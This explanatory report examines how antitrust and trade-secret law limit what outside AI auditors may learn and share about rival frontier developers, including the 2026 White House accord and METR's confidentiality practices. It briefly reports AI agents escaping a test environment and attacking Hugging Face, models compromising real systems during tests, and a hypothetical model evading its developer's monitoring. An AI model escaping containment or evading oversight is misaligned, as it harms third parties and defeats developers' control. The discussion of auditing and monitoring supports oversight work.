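# How independent trustees, auditors and public authorities handle rivals' secrets when they check shared AI safety rules

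## What rival AI companies may not learn about each other

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the most capable level, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, researchers and computer chips, but they share some safety rules because a company that delays a model for testing may lose business if its rivals don't do the same. An outside checker has to find out whether each company follows the shared rules. The checker may be an auditor (an outside body that checks a company against stated criteria), an evaluator (an auditor that mainly tests models), a trustee (an independent person or body that holds information or monitors conduct for others under a written mandate) or a public authority.

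Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, complicates checking shared safety rules. It forbids rivals to coordinate where they should compete, and exchanging competitively sensitive information can count as coordination. This means non-public facts, such as prices, costs, capacity, customers or release plans, that could lead a rival to compete less hard. Evidence that a company follows a safety rule often consists of such facts.

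Suppose several developers agree not to train a model using more than a certain amount of computation until an earlier model has passed a set of tests. To check compliance, an auditor has to know how many chips each company runs, when training began, how long it lasted and how the tests went. A rival with the same information could estimate the next model's cost, capability and release date. Some proposals would give checkers access to far more information. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside the companies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the legal problems, describes the access he has in mind as ongoing and employee-like.

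### Commercial facts, technical secrets and safety facts

Much of what a developer keeps to itself is ordinary commercial information, such as prices, computing capacity and the contracts behind it, training schedules, and release dates. Developers also have technical secrets, such as a model's architecture (the design of its network), its training methods, and what an unreleased model can do. A third kind of information concerns safety and includes incidents, vulnerabilities and test results. The table shows how a checker uses each kind of information and how a rival could use it.

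| Fact | Use to a checker | Use to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned or rented, cloud contracts | Confirming a limit on training computation | Estimating costs and how many customers the company can serve |
| Training schedule, release date | Confirming that tests came before training or launch | Timing its own launch, or relaxing until then |
| Prices, discounts, customers | Little, but they turn up in contracts and accounts | Matching prices, or not bothering to cut them |
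| Architecture, training methods | Judging whether a test or safeguard suits the model | Copying them |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Applying a rule that starts at a capability threshold | Learning how far ahead or behind it is |
| Vulnerabilities | Confirming that the company fixed them | Fixing the same fault in its own models |
| Incident reports | Finding failures of a safeguard | Avoiding the same failure, or winning over worried customers |
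| Test results | Deciding whether the company has met the rule | Inferring both capability and launch date |

Many safety facts, though not all, are harmless for rivals to share. A legal overview on Mondaq from autumn 2026 likens model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques to the technical data that companies already share about cyberattacks. It places model capabilities, release timing, training investment and deployment conditions much closer to the limit of what companies may legally share.

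A single incident can involve both safety information and commercial secrets. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Any developer would want to know how that happened. But according to Holland & Knight, about 95 percent of the agents ran an internal research model, and OpenAI afterwards paused one type of training and temporarily stopped work on its next-generation model, Astra. An honest incident report would therefore cover a safety failure, the abilities of an internal model and a delay to a flagship product. Cutting the report down to the safety part takes judgment, and whoever does it has to read the full report first.

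### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American provision, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover many ordinary business deals, so courts apply it in two ways, which Felstead (2026) explains for AI companies in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking whether they did harm in the particular case. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

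The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have described the rule of reason as a comparison of the market with and without the agreement. They ask whether the agreement makes it easier or more tempting for the companies to raise prices, or to cut output, quality, service or innovation. An agreement that doesn't affect prices but delays better models can therefore still harm competition in the legal sense, which is why pacing agreements (agreements to limit the speed or inputs of AI development) worry antitrust lawyers so much.

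Violating Section 1 requires an agreement, so a developer that decides on its own to hold back a model does not violate it. Exchanging information can bring companies within Section 1 in two ways. The exchange may be evidence of a hidden agreement to fix prices, or the companies' agreement to exchange the information may itself be unlawful.

In *United States v. Container Corp* (1969), the defendants shipped about 90 percent of the cardboard boxes made in the southeastern United States, and each would tell a competitor who asked the latest price it had charged or quoted. Nobody had promised to stick to a price list, and the U.S. Supreme Court said the case was unlike any other price decision it had rendered. It still found an antitrust violation, because the exchange had stabilized prices and chilled competition. The Court contrasted the arrangement with an older case in which a trade association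 had circulated statistics without identifying the parties to specific transactions. In *United States v. Container Corp. of America, et al* (1970), the U.S. District Court, M.D. North Carolina, then barred the box makers from exchanging details of specific sales to identified customers where the purpose or effect was to stabilize prices.

How much of this applies to AI is debatable. Cardboard boxes were interchangeable, demand for them did not respond much to price, and sellers competed on price alone. Frontier models differ from one another and improve within months. But there are only a few leading AI developers, so each can more easily act on what it learns about the others.

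*Container* left some doubt about whether exchanging prices was illegal per se. The Supreme Court removed that doubt in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), a criminal case about plasterboard makers who had telephoned one another to verify the prices they were offering. The Court said such exchanges are not illegal per se, because they do not always harm competition and can even make markets work better. Their legality depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

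In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court came close to giving a checklist for judging when information exchanges between rivals may harm competition. An employee alleged that fourteen oil and petrochemical companies had kept pay down by sharing detailed salary data. The court let the claim proceed even though the complaint rested on the exchange itself, not on an agreement to fix salaries. It considered whether coordination could work in that market, how current and specific the data were, and whether the public could see them. A confidential report of a named company's current computing capacity raises concern on all three counts about the data. Companies also compete for staff, so the same concern applies to pay, which an auditor may learn when checking whether a developer employs enough safety researchers.

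A good motive gives companies only limited protection under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, of its panel of antitrust experts, one expert cited this case as arguably barring agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. On that view, a safety purpose can help explain why companies need to share a particular fact, but it can't justify an agreement to compete less.

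### Article 101 and the EU's stricter view of a single disclosure

The European counterpart, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, bans agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly replace the risks of competing with practical cooperation, without going as far as an agreement. If a practice restricts competition by object, the authority need not prove any actual effect. The companies can still argue under Article 101(3) that the benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers, but they must prove it. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

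In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors could be enough to breach competition law. Representatives of five Dutch mobile operators had met once, in June 2001, and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers for signing up subscribers. The court presumed that companies that stay active in the market use what they have learned from a competitor, unless they prove otherwise. It did not matter that dealers' commissions are not consumer prices. Merely receiving a rival's release date is therefore a legal problem for an AI developer, even if the companies never discuss it again.

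Under its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission is ready to treat exchanges of information about current and future production capacity, business strategy and future product features that matter to consumers as restrictions by object. For AI companies, that means computing capacity, training plans and the next model. The guidelines also cover indirect exchange through a third party, such as a common supplier, a platform or a shared algorithm. A company that gives data to the intermediary can be liable if it agreed or intended that the data should reach a competitor, or if it could reasonably have foreseen this and accepted the risk.

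The Commission describes ways to share data more safely. Companies may have a trustee or a clean team receive and process the data. A clean team is a small group inside a company that takes no part in its commercial operations and works under strict confidentiality rules. Participants in a data pool should in principle see only their own figures and the final aggregated ones. Aggregation combines several firms' figures and is meant to stop anyone from inferring a single firm's. Whether it works depends on how many firms there are and how unequal they are, and there may be too few frontier developers for it to work well.

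### The auditor as a possible hub

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, rival companies (the spokes) coordinate through a third party (the hub) instead of directly. Before American courts treat such an arrangement as one conspiracy among competitors, they also look for a "rim", an understanding among the companies themselves. Separate contracts with the same supplier do not count as a rim.

A shared auditor, which checks several rivals under the same rules, resembles the hub in a hub-and-spoke arrangement because each company discloses information to it. Sharing an auditor is not in itself unlawful, since rivals have always used the same banks and law firms. The danger is that the auditor could reveal one company's information to the others through a report, a benchmark or an indiscreet remark.

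Plaintiffs and competition authorities are looking for rivals that exchange information through a third party. In July 2026 several large food companies sued American sugar producers, alleging that the producers had used a market analyst, Commodity Information, to pass non-public price and supply data to one another. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes that suit and a similar one from September. The British competition authority is investigating suspected information-sharing among hotel chains through a common data provider. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) interprets two recent federal appeals decisions on pricing software as depending on whether the tool pools competitors' non-public information. On that reading, the claim fails if the tool works on each client's data separately.

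That distinction favours an auditor who measures each developer against a fixed standard over one who ranks developers against each other or tells each how far it is behind the others. The cases concern pricing, and no court has applied them to a safety audit.

AI companies already have their own intermediary, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement between firms. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the sharing works, so outsiders can't easily judge what information the Forum passes back to its members.

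### American guidance and the gap since 2024

The most useful official guidance is the 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, in which the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission told companies that antitrust law should not stop them from warning each other about cyberattacks. The agencies first look at the purpose of the exchange, which here is protecting networks. They then look at the nature of the information. The digital fingerprint of a virus or the source address of an attack is technical, and very different from current prices, output or business plans. Finally, they ask whether the exchange is likely to harm competition. Safeguards that keep sensitive facts out of the exchange lower that risk, but companies that use it as a cover for price fixing can't rely on the guidance.

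The statement relies on a letter that the Justice Department sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit serving energy companies. The institute wanted to circulate best practices, vulnerabilities and eventually live data about attacks. The department had no objection so long as the discussions were limited to physical and cyber security and the institute kept its ban on discussing prices, purchasing and "future product innovation". On those terms, AI developers could share a known way to defeat a model's safeguards, but they would struggle to discuss the dangers of an unreleased model because it is a future product.

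Felstead explains that Congress exempted the exchange of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

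For everything else, companies used to consult the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in 2000. The agencies were more worried about companies sharing information on prices, output, costs or strategic planning than on other subjects, and more worried about current and future plans than about the past. They also offered a "safety zone", which, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, covered collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. An arrangement among the leading frontier developers would very probably have been too big to qualify.

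In December 2024 the Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors. They argued that the guidelines did not reflect two decades of case law, relied on other policies no longer in force, risked creating safe harbors with no basis in statute and did not address technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing. The FTC voted 3–2, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). The agencies expressly kept the 2014 cybersecurity statement.

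On February 23, 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department opened a public inquiry into replacing the withdrawn guidance. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the withdrawal, was by then chair of the FTC. In the Justice Department's announcement, the agencies asked which topics and technologies needed guidance and gave information and data sharing as an example. Comments closed in May, and by July the agencies had issued nothing, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) also described the revision that month as still in progress. In November, most of the experts on the Chamber's panel opposed an exemption for AI safety cooperation but said that guidance would help, so it was evidently still lacking.

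A company that wants an answer sooner can ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. The department relaunched the program on July 8, 2026, and four weeks later withdrew a letter it had given to Institutional Shareholder Services in 1987. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) uses the two events together to discuss the value and limits of such guidance. In September the department's acting antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, said the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet with the frontier laboratories, but Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* quotes him as saying that nobody had asked for a meeting. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*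 has since reported that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

Even new guidance would limit only the agencies' own discretion. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, and a judge could disagree with the agencies. This kind of uncertainty may already have affected safety work. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public, and Felstead suggests they may have done so because they feared regulators.

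### Collusion and stolen secrets

People who worry about a shared checker often have two harms in mind. One is collusion, in which the companies learn each other's plans and compete less, so customers keep paying high prices or wait longer for better products. The other is the loss of a trade secret, which hurts the company that owned it because a rival copies the work and competes harder. Holland & Knight lists trade secrets among the legal risks that remain for AI companies after dealing with antitrust.

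Consent matters differently in trade secret law and competition law. If Anthropic chooses to license a training method to Google, no one has stolen anything. If the two companies choose to swap release dates, their consent is what makes the swap an agreement between competitors. A confidentiality contract would keep the dates from outsiders but would not protect customers, who might never find out why both launches were delayed.

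Antitrust risk usually falls when everyone, including customers, can see the same figures. But publishing a training method permanently ends its trade secret protection, because the law protects a trade secret only while it is not generally known and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Aggregation also helps only with antitrust risk. An auditor can add up the computing capacity of several companies and release the total, but cannot average their model architectures.

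Technical secrets and launch plans also leak in different ways. An engineer who leaves an auditing firm for a developer can bring a rival's technique without any agreement between the two developers, so Section 1 may not apply. The usual defences are information barriers (rules and technical controls that keep information from people who don't need it) and limits on where staff may work next. Stronger technical tools could keep even the checker from seeing a model's inner workings. But if the shared rule bars release until a model passes, rivals can learn about a launch delay even when the checker publishes only a verdict and the model's design stays secret, because a verdict of "not yet" implies that the launch has slipped.

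## The White House accord: each company hires its own auditor

The simplest way to stop an auditor from passing secrets between rivals is for each company to hire its own. Six companies adopted roughly this approach on September 29, 2026, when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies' signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Later government statements name SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is part of SpaceX.

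### The four layers and their deadlines

The accord takes up a single page, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and then sets out four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into computer systems.
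2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices".

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review explains that it sets no penalties, no federal agency supervises compliance and nobody certifies the results, so these audits differ from those that some state laws require. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to write the steps into law later.

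The government doesn't choose or approve the auditors either, possibly in part for political reasons. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work because many have ties to effective altruism, whose supporters generally favor slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience" before he attended the signing lunch.

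The accord originally had no dates. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Force met the six companies on December 3, and they agreed on some deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors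 to finish their work.

The deadlines are in an awkward order because the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need even minimum standards. An auditor that starts in December could help write the standards in January, but would then be judging its own work. It could instead begin by testing models, which is useful but doesn't show whether the company's controls meet any particular standard.

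### The auditors named so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have both named outside evaluators and linked them to the accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, named the non-profit METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. On November 16, OpenAI also named METR, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments support its commitments under the accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX appear not to have named an auditor by early December.

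The table covers the evaluators other than METR. Its details about the agreements come mainly from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Client | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with possible redactions |
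| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Training runs, using tools that analyze a model's internal workings | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
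| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model behavior, adversarial testing and safeguards | Limited rights at this early stage |

None of these is an audit of everything in the accord's first layer. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, and Goodfire's work looks more like technical help with training than an audit. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four engagements addresses whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. He still finds it plausible that OpenAI has met the accord, because it requires so little detail.

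### Where the findings go

Suppose Google's auditor discovers that an unreleased model can avoid Google's monitoring. Under the accord, the auditor reports this to a committee of Google's board, which must make sure Google fixes the problem. OpenAI learns nothing about the model, its abilities or any delay to its launch. This arrangement carries very little risk under competition law because the raw information stays between one company and the auditor it hired.

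But OpenAI also doesn't learn about the weakness, which its own models may share. Customers and the public may not find out either, because the companies did not promise to publish their audits. The National Law Review warns that the public may have to rely on the companies' own statements about whether they passed.

Publishing the reports would help, but it wouldn't make the companies comparable. A report on whether OpenAI's training encourages sabotage can't be compared with a review of Anthropic's work on biological weapons to see which company is safer. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so two companies could both pass while meeting quite different requirements. A common list of controls, with a public answer on whether each company has them, would allow a comparison and reveal much less than a ranking would. The signatories have not yet agreed on such a list.

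Anything an auditor publishes also reaches competitors, so most of the bargaining has been about redactions. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more open in the talks. Redaction is difficult because the same fact may be both valuable intellectual property and important evidence about a model's risks. For example, a new training method might be the reason a model both outperforms its rivals and hides its mistakes.

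Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions and limitations "meta-transparency".

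These rights let a reader know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters, without giving rivals the fact itself. They don't help much if the missing evidence was the main reason to believe the conclusion. Apollo would also need to describe redactions carefully, because if it noted that OpenAI had removed two pages on a new memory system, competitors would learn that the system exists.

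### When two companies hire the same firm

The signatories did not agree to use different auditors, and few organizations can examine a frontier model, so some overlap was likely. It has already happened with METR. For its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating company and let the companies approve which non-public information it disclosed.

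Whether a shared firm becomes a hub for its clients depends on what it does with their information. Someone who reviews Anthropic's training schedule and then advises OpenAI can't forget the schedule, and may unintentionally let it affect the advice. Separate teams, separate computer systems and a rule against telling clients how they compare with each other all reduce this risk. The protocols for assessors that OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

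The opposite problem is that a shared firm can keep quiet about something its other clients need to know. Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests on AI models, worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In 2026 all three disclosed that their models had compromised real computer systems during tests involving Irregular. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines connected to the internet while the models were told they had no access. An Irregular spokesperson described the three incidents as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company would not say, when asked, whether other clients had been affected.

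Irregular was a testing contractor, not an auditor under the accord, but an auditor with several clients could be in the same position. A shared firm can repeat one mistake at every company it works for. It is also the first that can see that the incidents have a common cause, but ordinary confidentiality terms may discourage it from telling anyone.

This seems fixable, at least for faults in the auditor's own tools. An auditor could warn all its clients that a test environment was open to the internet without naming the company whose model got out. Contracts could require such a warning within a few days. Warning clients is harder when the fault is in one client's model or safeguards, because an auditor has only a handful of clients and the others may guess which one it is. The auditor would have to describe the weakness in general terms and leave out the model, the date and anything about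 the client's plans.

### What the companies may discuss when they meet

Although each company hires its own auditor, the accord also commits the companies to regular meetings on standards, which is where competition law matters most under this arrangement. The accord has no legal force, so a White House signature doesn't exempt the companies from that law. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC in February, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the December meeting. His presence may reassure the companies, but it doesn't give them a legal defense.

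The companies could agree on how to isolate a test environment, what counts as an incident, what records a company should keep for its auditor, or what training an auditor needs. These are mostly technical matters, and the companies can discuss them without saying anything about their next models. At the December meeting they also discussed recent AI discoveries in cryptography, which the government does not consider "an immediate and widespread threat".

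Trouble is more likely when companies move from discussing a general rule to discussing their particular plans. "Companies should finish these tests before release" is a general rule, although it could still be challenged if it restricted competition without good reason. A company that says "Our tests will finish in March" is in effect revealing its launch date. The roadmaps due by December 31 could cause the same problem if a company ties a new control to a named, unreleased model. Publishing the roadmap is better than showing it only to rivals, but leaving the model out would be better still.

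The companies could also run into antitrust trouble in how they deal with auditors. They are the main buyers of these audits, so an agreement on what to pay would look like price fixing. A joint decision to stop using an auditor who had been too critical could look like a boycott, and would also be bad for safety. Each company would be wise to negotiate its own fees and choose its own firm.

The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, shows how an industry body can handle some of this. Four of the accord's six signatories already belong to it. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Information about vulnerabilities and threats is close to the cybersecurity information that American regulators have long allowed companies to exchange. Sharing information about capabilities is riskier, because a warning that models can now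 do something dangerous may reveal that one company has such a model.

By April 2026 members were also using the Forum to share information on model copying, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Members have a common interest here as victims. Telling each other what such an attack looks like, or which network addresses it comes from, is much like reporting a cyberattack. Deciding together which customers to cut off would be legally riskier, even if some of those customers were copying models. It is safer for members to share the warning signs and each decide what to do about its own customers.

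The Forum does not audit its members, however. They choose what to report to it, so it can pass on a warning that a company wants to give but can't show whether the company has withheld anything else. It could help the signatories write common standards, but someone else would have to check compliance.

### How much an auditor has to see

Charnock and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things that an evaluator may receive: access to the model, information about it and time to study it. They then describe three levels of access:

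- **AL1:** the evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers, with minimal further information. This is known as black-box access.
- **AL2:** the evaluator gets partial access to the model beyond its ordinary answers, and substantial information about it.
- **AL3:** the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings and gets comprehensive information. This is known as white-box access.

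More access makes it less likely that an evaluator will miss a dangerous ability, but also creates more security risk.

These levels are designed for testing models, but the accord's auditors have to find out whether a company's controls work. Full access to a model's internals would not show whether staff ignored an alarm. To find that out, an auditor needs monitoring records, internal messages and conversations with employees, and may not need the model's architecture at all. An auditor could therefore examine much of the company while seeing little of its most valuable technology.

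Anthropic's system is partly built this way. CNA describes three tiers of evaluator access that the company is developing. In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. The third adds access similar to an employee's but still excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Excluding customer data makes sense for competition as well as privacy, since an auditor rarely needs to know who buys from Anthropic.

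OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access in September, and critics say the November agreements fall short of that promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. thezvi adds that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and that Transluce's first engagement lasts only six weeks. Apollo has a team of six for four months.

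Protecting intellectual property is a legitimate reason to withhold information from a report. It's a weaker reason to withhold it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and works on the company's premises, though some risk of a leak remains. Letting the company choose which employees the auditor interviews worries me mainly because the company can leave out those who know about a problem.

 

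Employees may also hesitate to speak to auditors. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give the remaining staff a reason to be careful. Written rules on what employees may tell an auditor would protect both employees and the company's secrets.

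The access an auditor needs also depends on how far it trusts the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. At the low end, an auditor can accept many of the company's own records. To rule out deception, it would have to keep comparing those records with other evidence, such as computer logs, contracts and spending. It would then know the company's capacity and training schedule almost as well as the company's managers do. Rules on what the auditor may share are therefore more important at higher levels, particularly if it has other clients in the industry.

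### Independence and who picks the auditor

The signatories did not define an independent auditor or say what qualifications one needs. Avani Desai, the head of the assessment firm Schellman, criticizes this omission in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). She argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

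Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter requirements could bring it business. That's a reason to be wary of Desai's preference for accreditation. But the gap she describes is real, and The National Law Review identifies much the same one. She also concedes that professional auditors don't necessarily understand AI models, and that people who test models don't necessarily know how to audit a company.

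Existing arrangements show how hard it is to keep auditors independent of the companies they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. It also acknowledged that there were no standards for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund them. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making it one of its assessors. Goodfire turned the offer down, which counts in its favor, but OpenAI is still not an ordinary client because it might one day buy Goodfire.

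In June 2026 Anthropic had proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. Better qualifications don't stop a company from choosing an auditor it expects to be lenient and dropping one that isn't, but assigning auditors would address this. Whoever made the assignments could also avoid sending the same people to two rivals, or require an information barrier when that was unavoidable.

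Rating evaluators would create a new confidentiality problem, because the rater would have to look at some of the evidence behind each evaluator's reports and would gradually collect sensitive facts about every developer. The rater could limit this by reviewing a sample of files on each developer's premises and keeping only a score. The developers should not do the rating, since they would be reading about each other's models.

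## METR: one evaluator holding several rivals' secrets

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that both Anthropic and OpenAI named as an evaluator, already knows things about each company that the other is not allowed to learn. It studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them. METR has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it tests some models before their release. Its dated publication list, *Updates*, includes summaries of such tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The people who ran each test had good reason to expect a launch, which the other company would have liked to know about.

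### Six levels, codenames and separate code

In February 2026 METR published an outline of how it protects confidential information. The outline sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, and covers METR's relationships with companies, its policy work and its funding, as well as the models it tests. At the strictest level, only the researchers who work on an unreleased model may know what it can do, when METR is testing it or which company made it.

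Documents and Slack channels carry their level as a prefix, so people don't have to remember it. Nobody can share a document outside METR without first marking it for that purpose. When a company provides an unreleased model, METR also separates that model from its other work:

1. Staff generate an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it whenever they discuss the model. The developer becomes the "playful-panda lab", even in a conversation between two people who both know which company it is.
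2. They make a secret copy of METR's testing and analysis code, which only the people working on that evaluation can open.
3. Only those people can send the model prompts or read its answers.

The separate code matters because METR's testing agents are public and its core team can read the usual analysis code. If someone edited the shared version to handle a new kind of output, colleagues could work out something about the model.

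These barriers limit who sees each model, but they don't stop one person from seeing two rivals' models. METR's outline mentions no rule against a researcher testing Anthropic's model one month and OpenAI's the next. Codenames don't help, because the researcher would know what both stand for. The companies have noticed this problem. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* says that measures under discussion in October 2026 included barring evaluators who work inside one company from working at another at the same time. An evaluator could still move from one company to the other a week later, unless the contract also required a gap.

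METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which requires an outside accountant to examine whether an organization's security controls are suitably designed on a particular date. It doesn't show that the controls kept working over the following six months, which a Type II report would test.

### Why "no" can be a revealing answer

METR's rules also cover conversation. Staff may criticize a company on specific points if they rely only on public information. For example, they can say that its safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that one company's model did better than another's on METR's tests. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model that comes close to being able to do a certain task.

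An outsider could make that sweeping statement without revealing anything. But if someone who has seen unreleased models at several companies makes it, each company learns that its rivals are still behind. A company that knows it is ahead has less reason to hurry its next model or cut its prices.

METR also warns staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something. Suppose a journalist asks a researcher whether METR is testing an unreleased model from Google, then asks the same about Meta and OpenAI. The researcher truthfully says no to the first two and declines to comment on the third. The journalist now has good reason to think OpenAI has a new model on the way. There are so few frontier developers that two or three honest denials may be enough to identify the one METR is working with. A change in the answer can reveal the same information, for example if the researcher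 said "no" about OpenAI in March and "no comment" in April. The only safe policy is to decline every such question, even when the answer is harmless.

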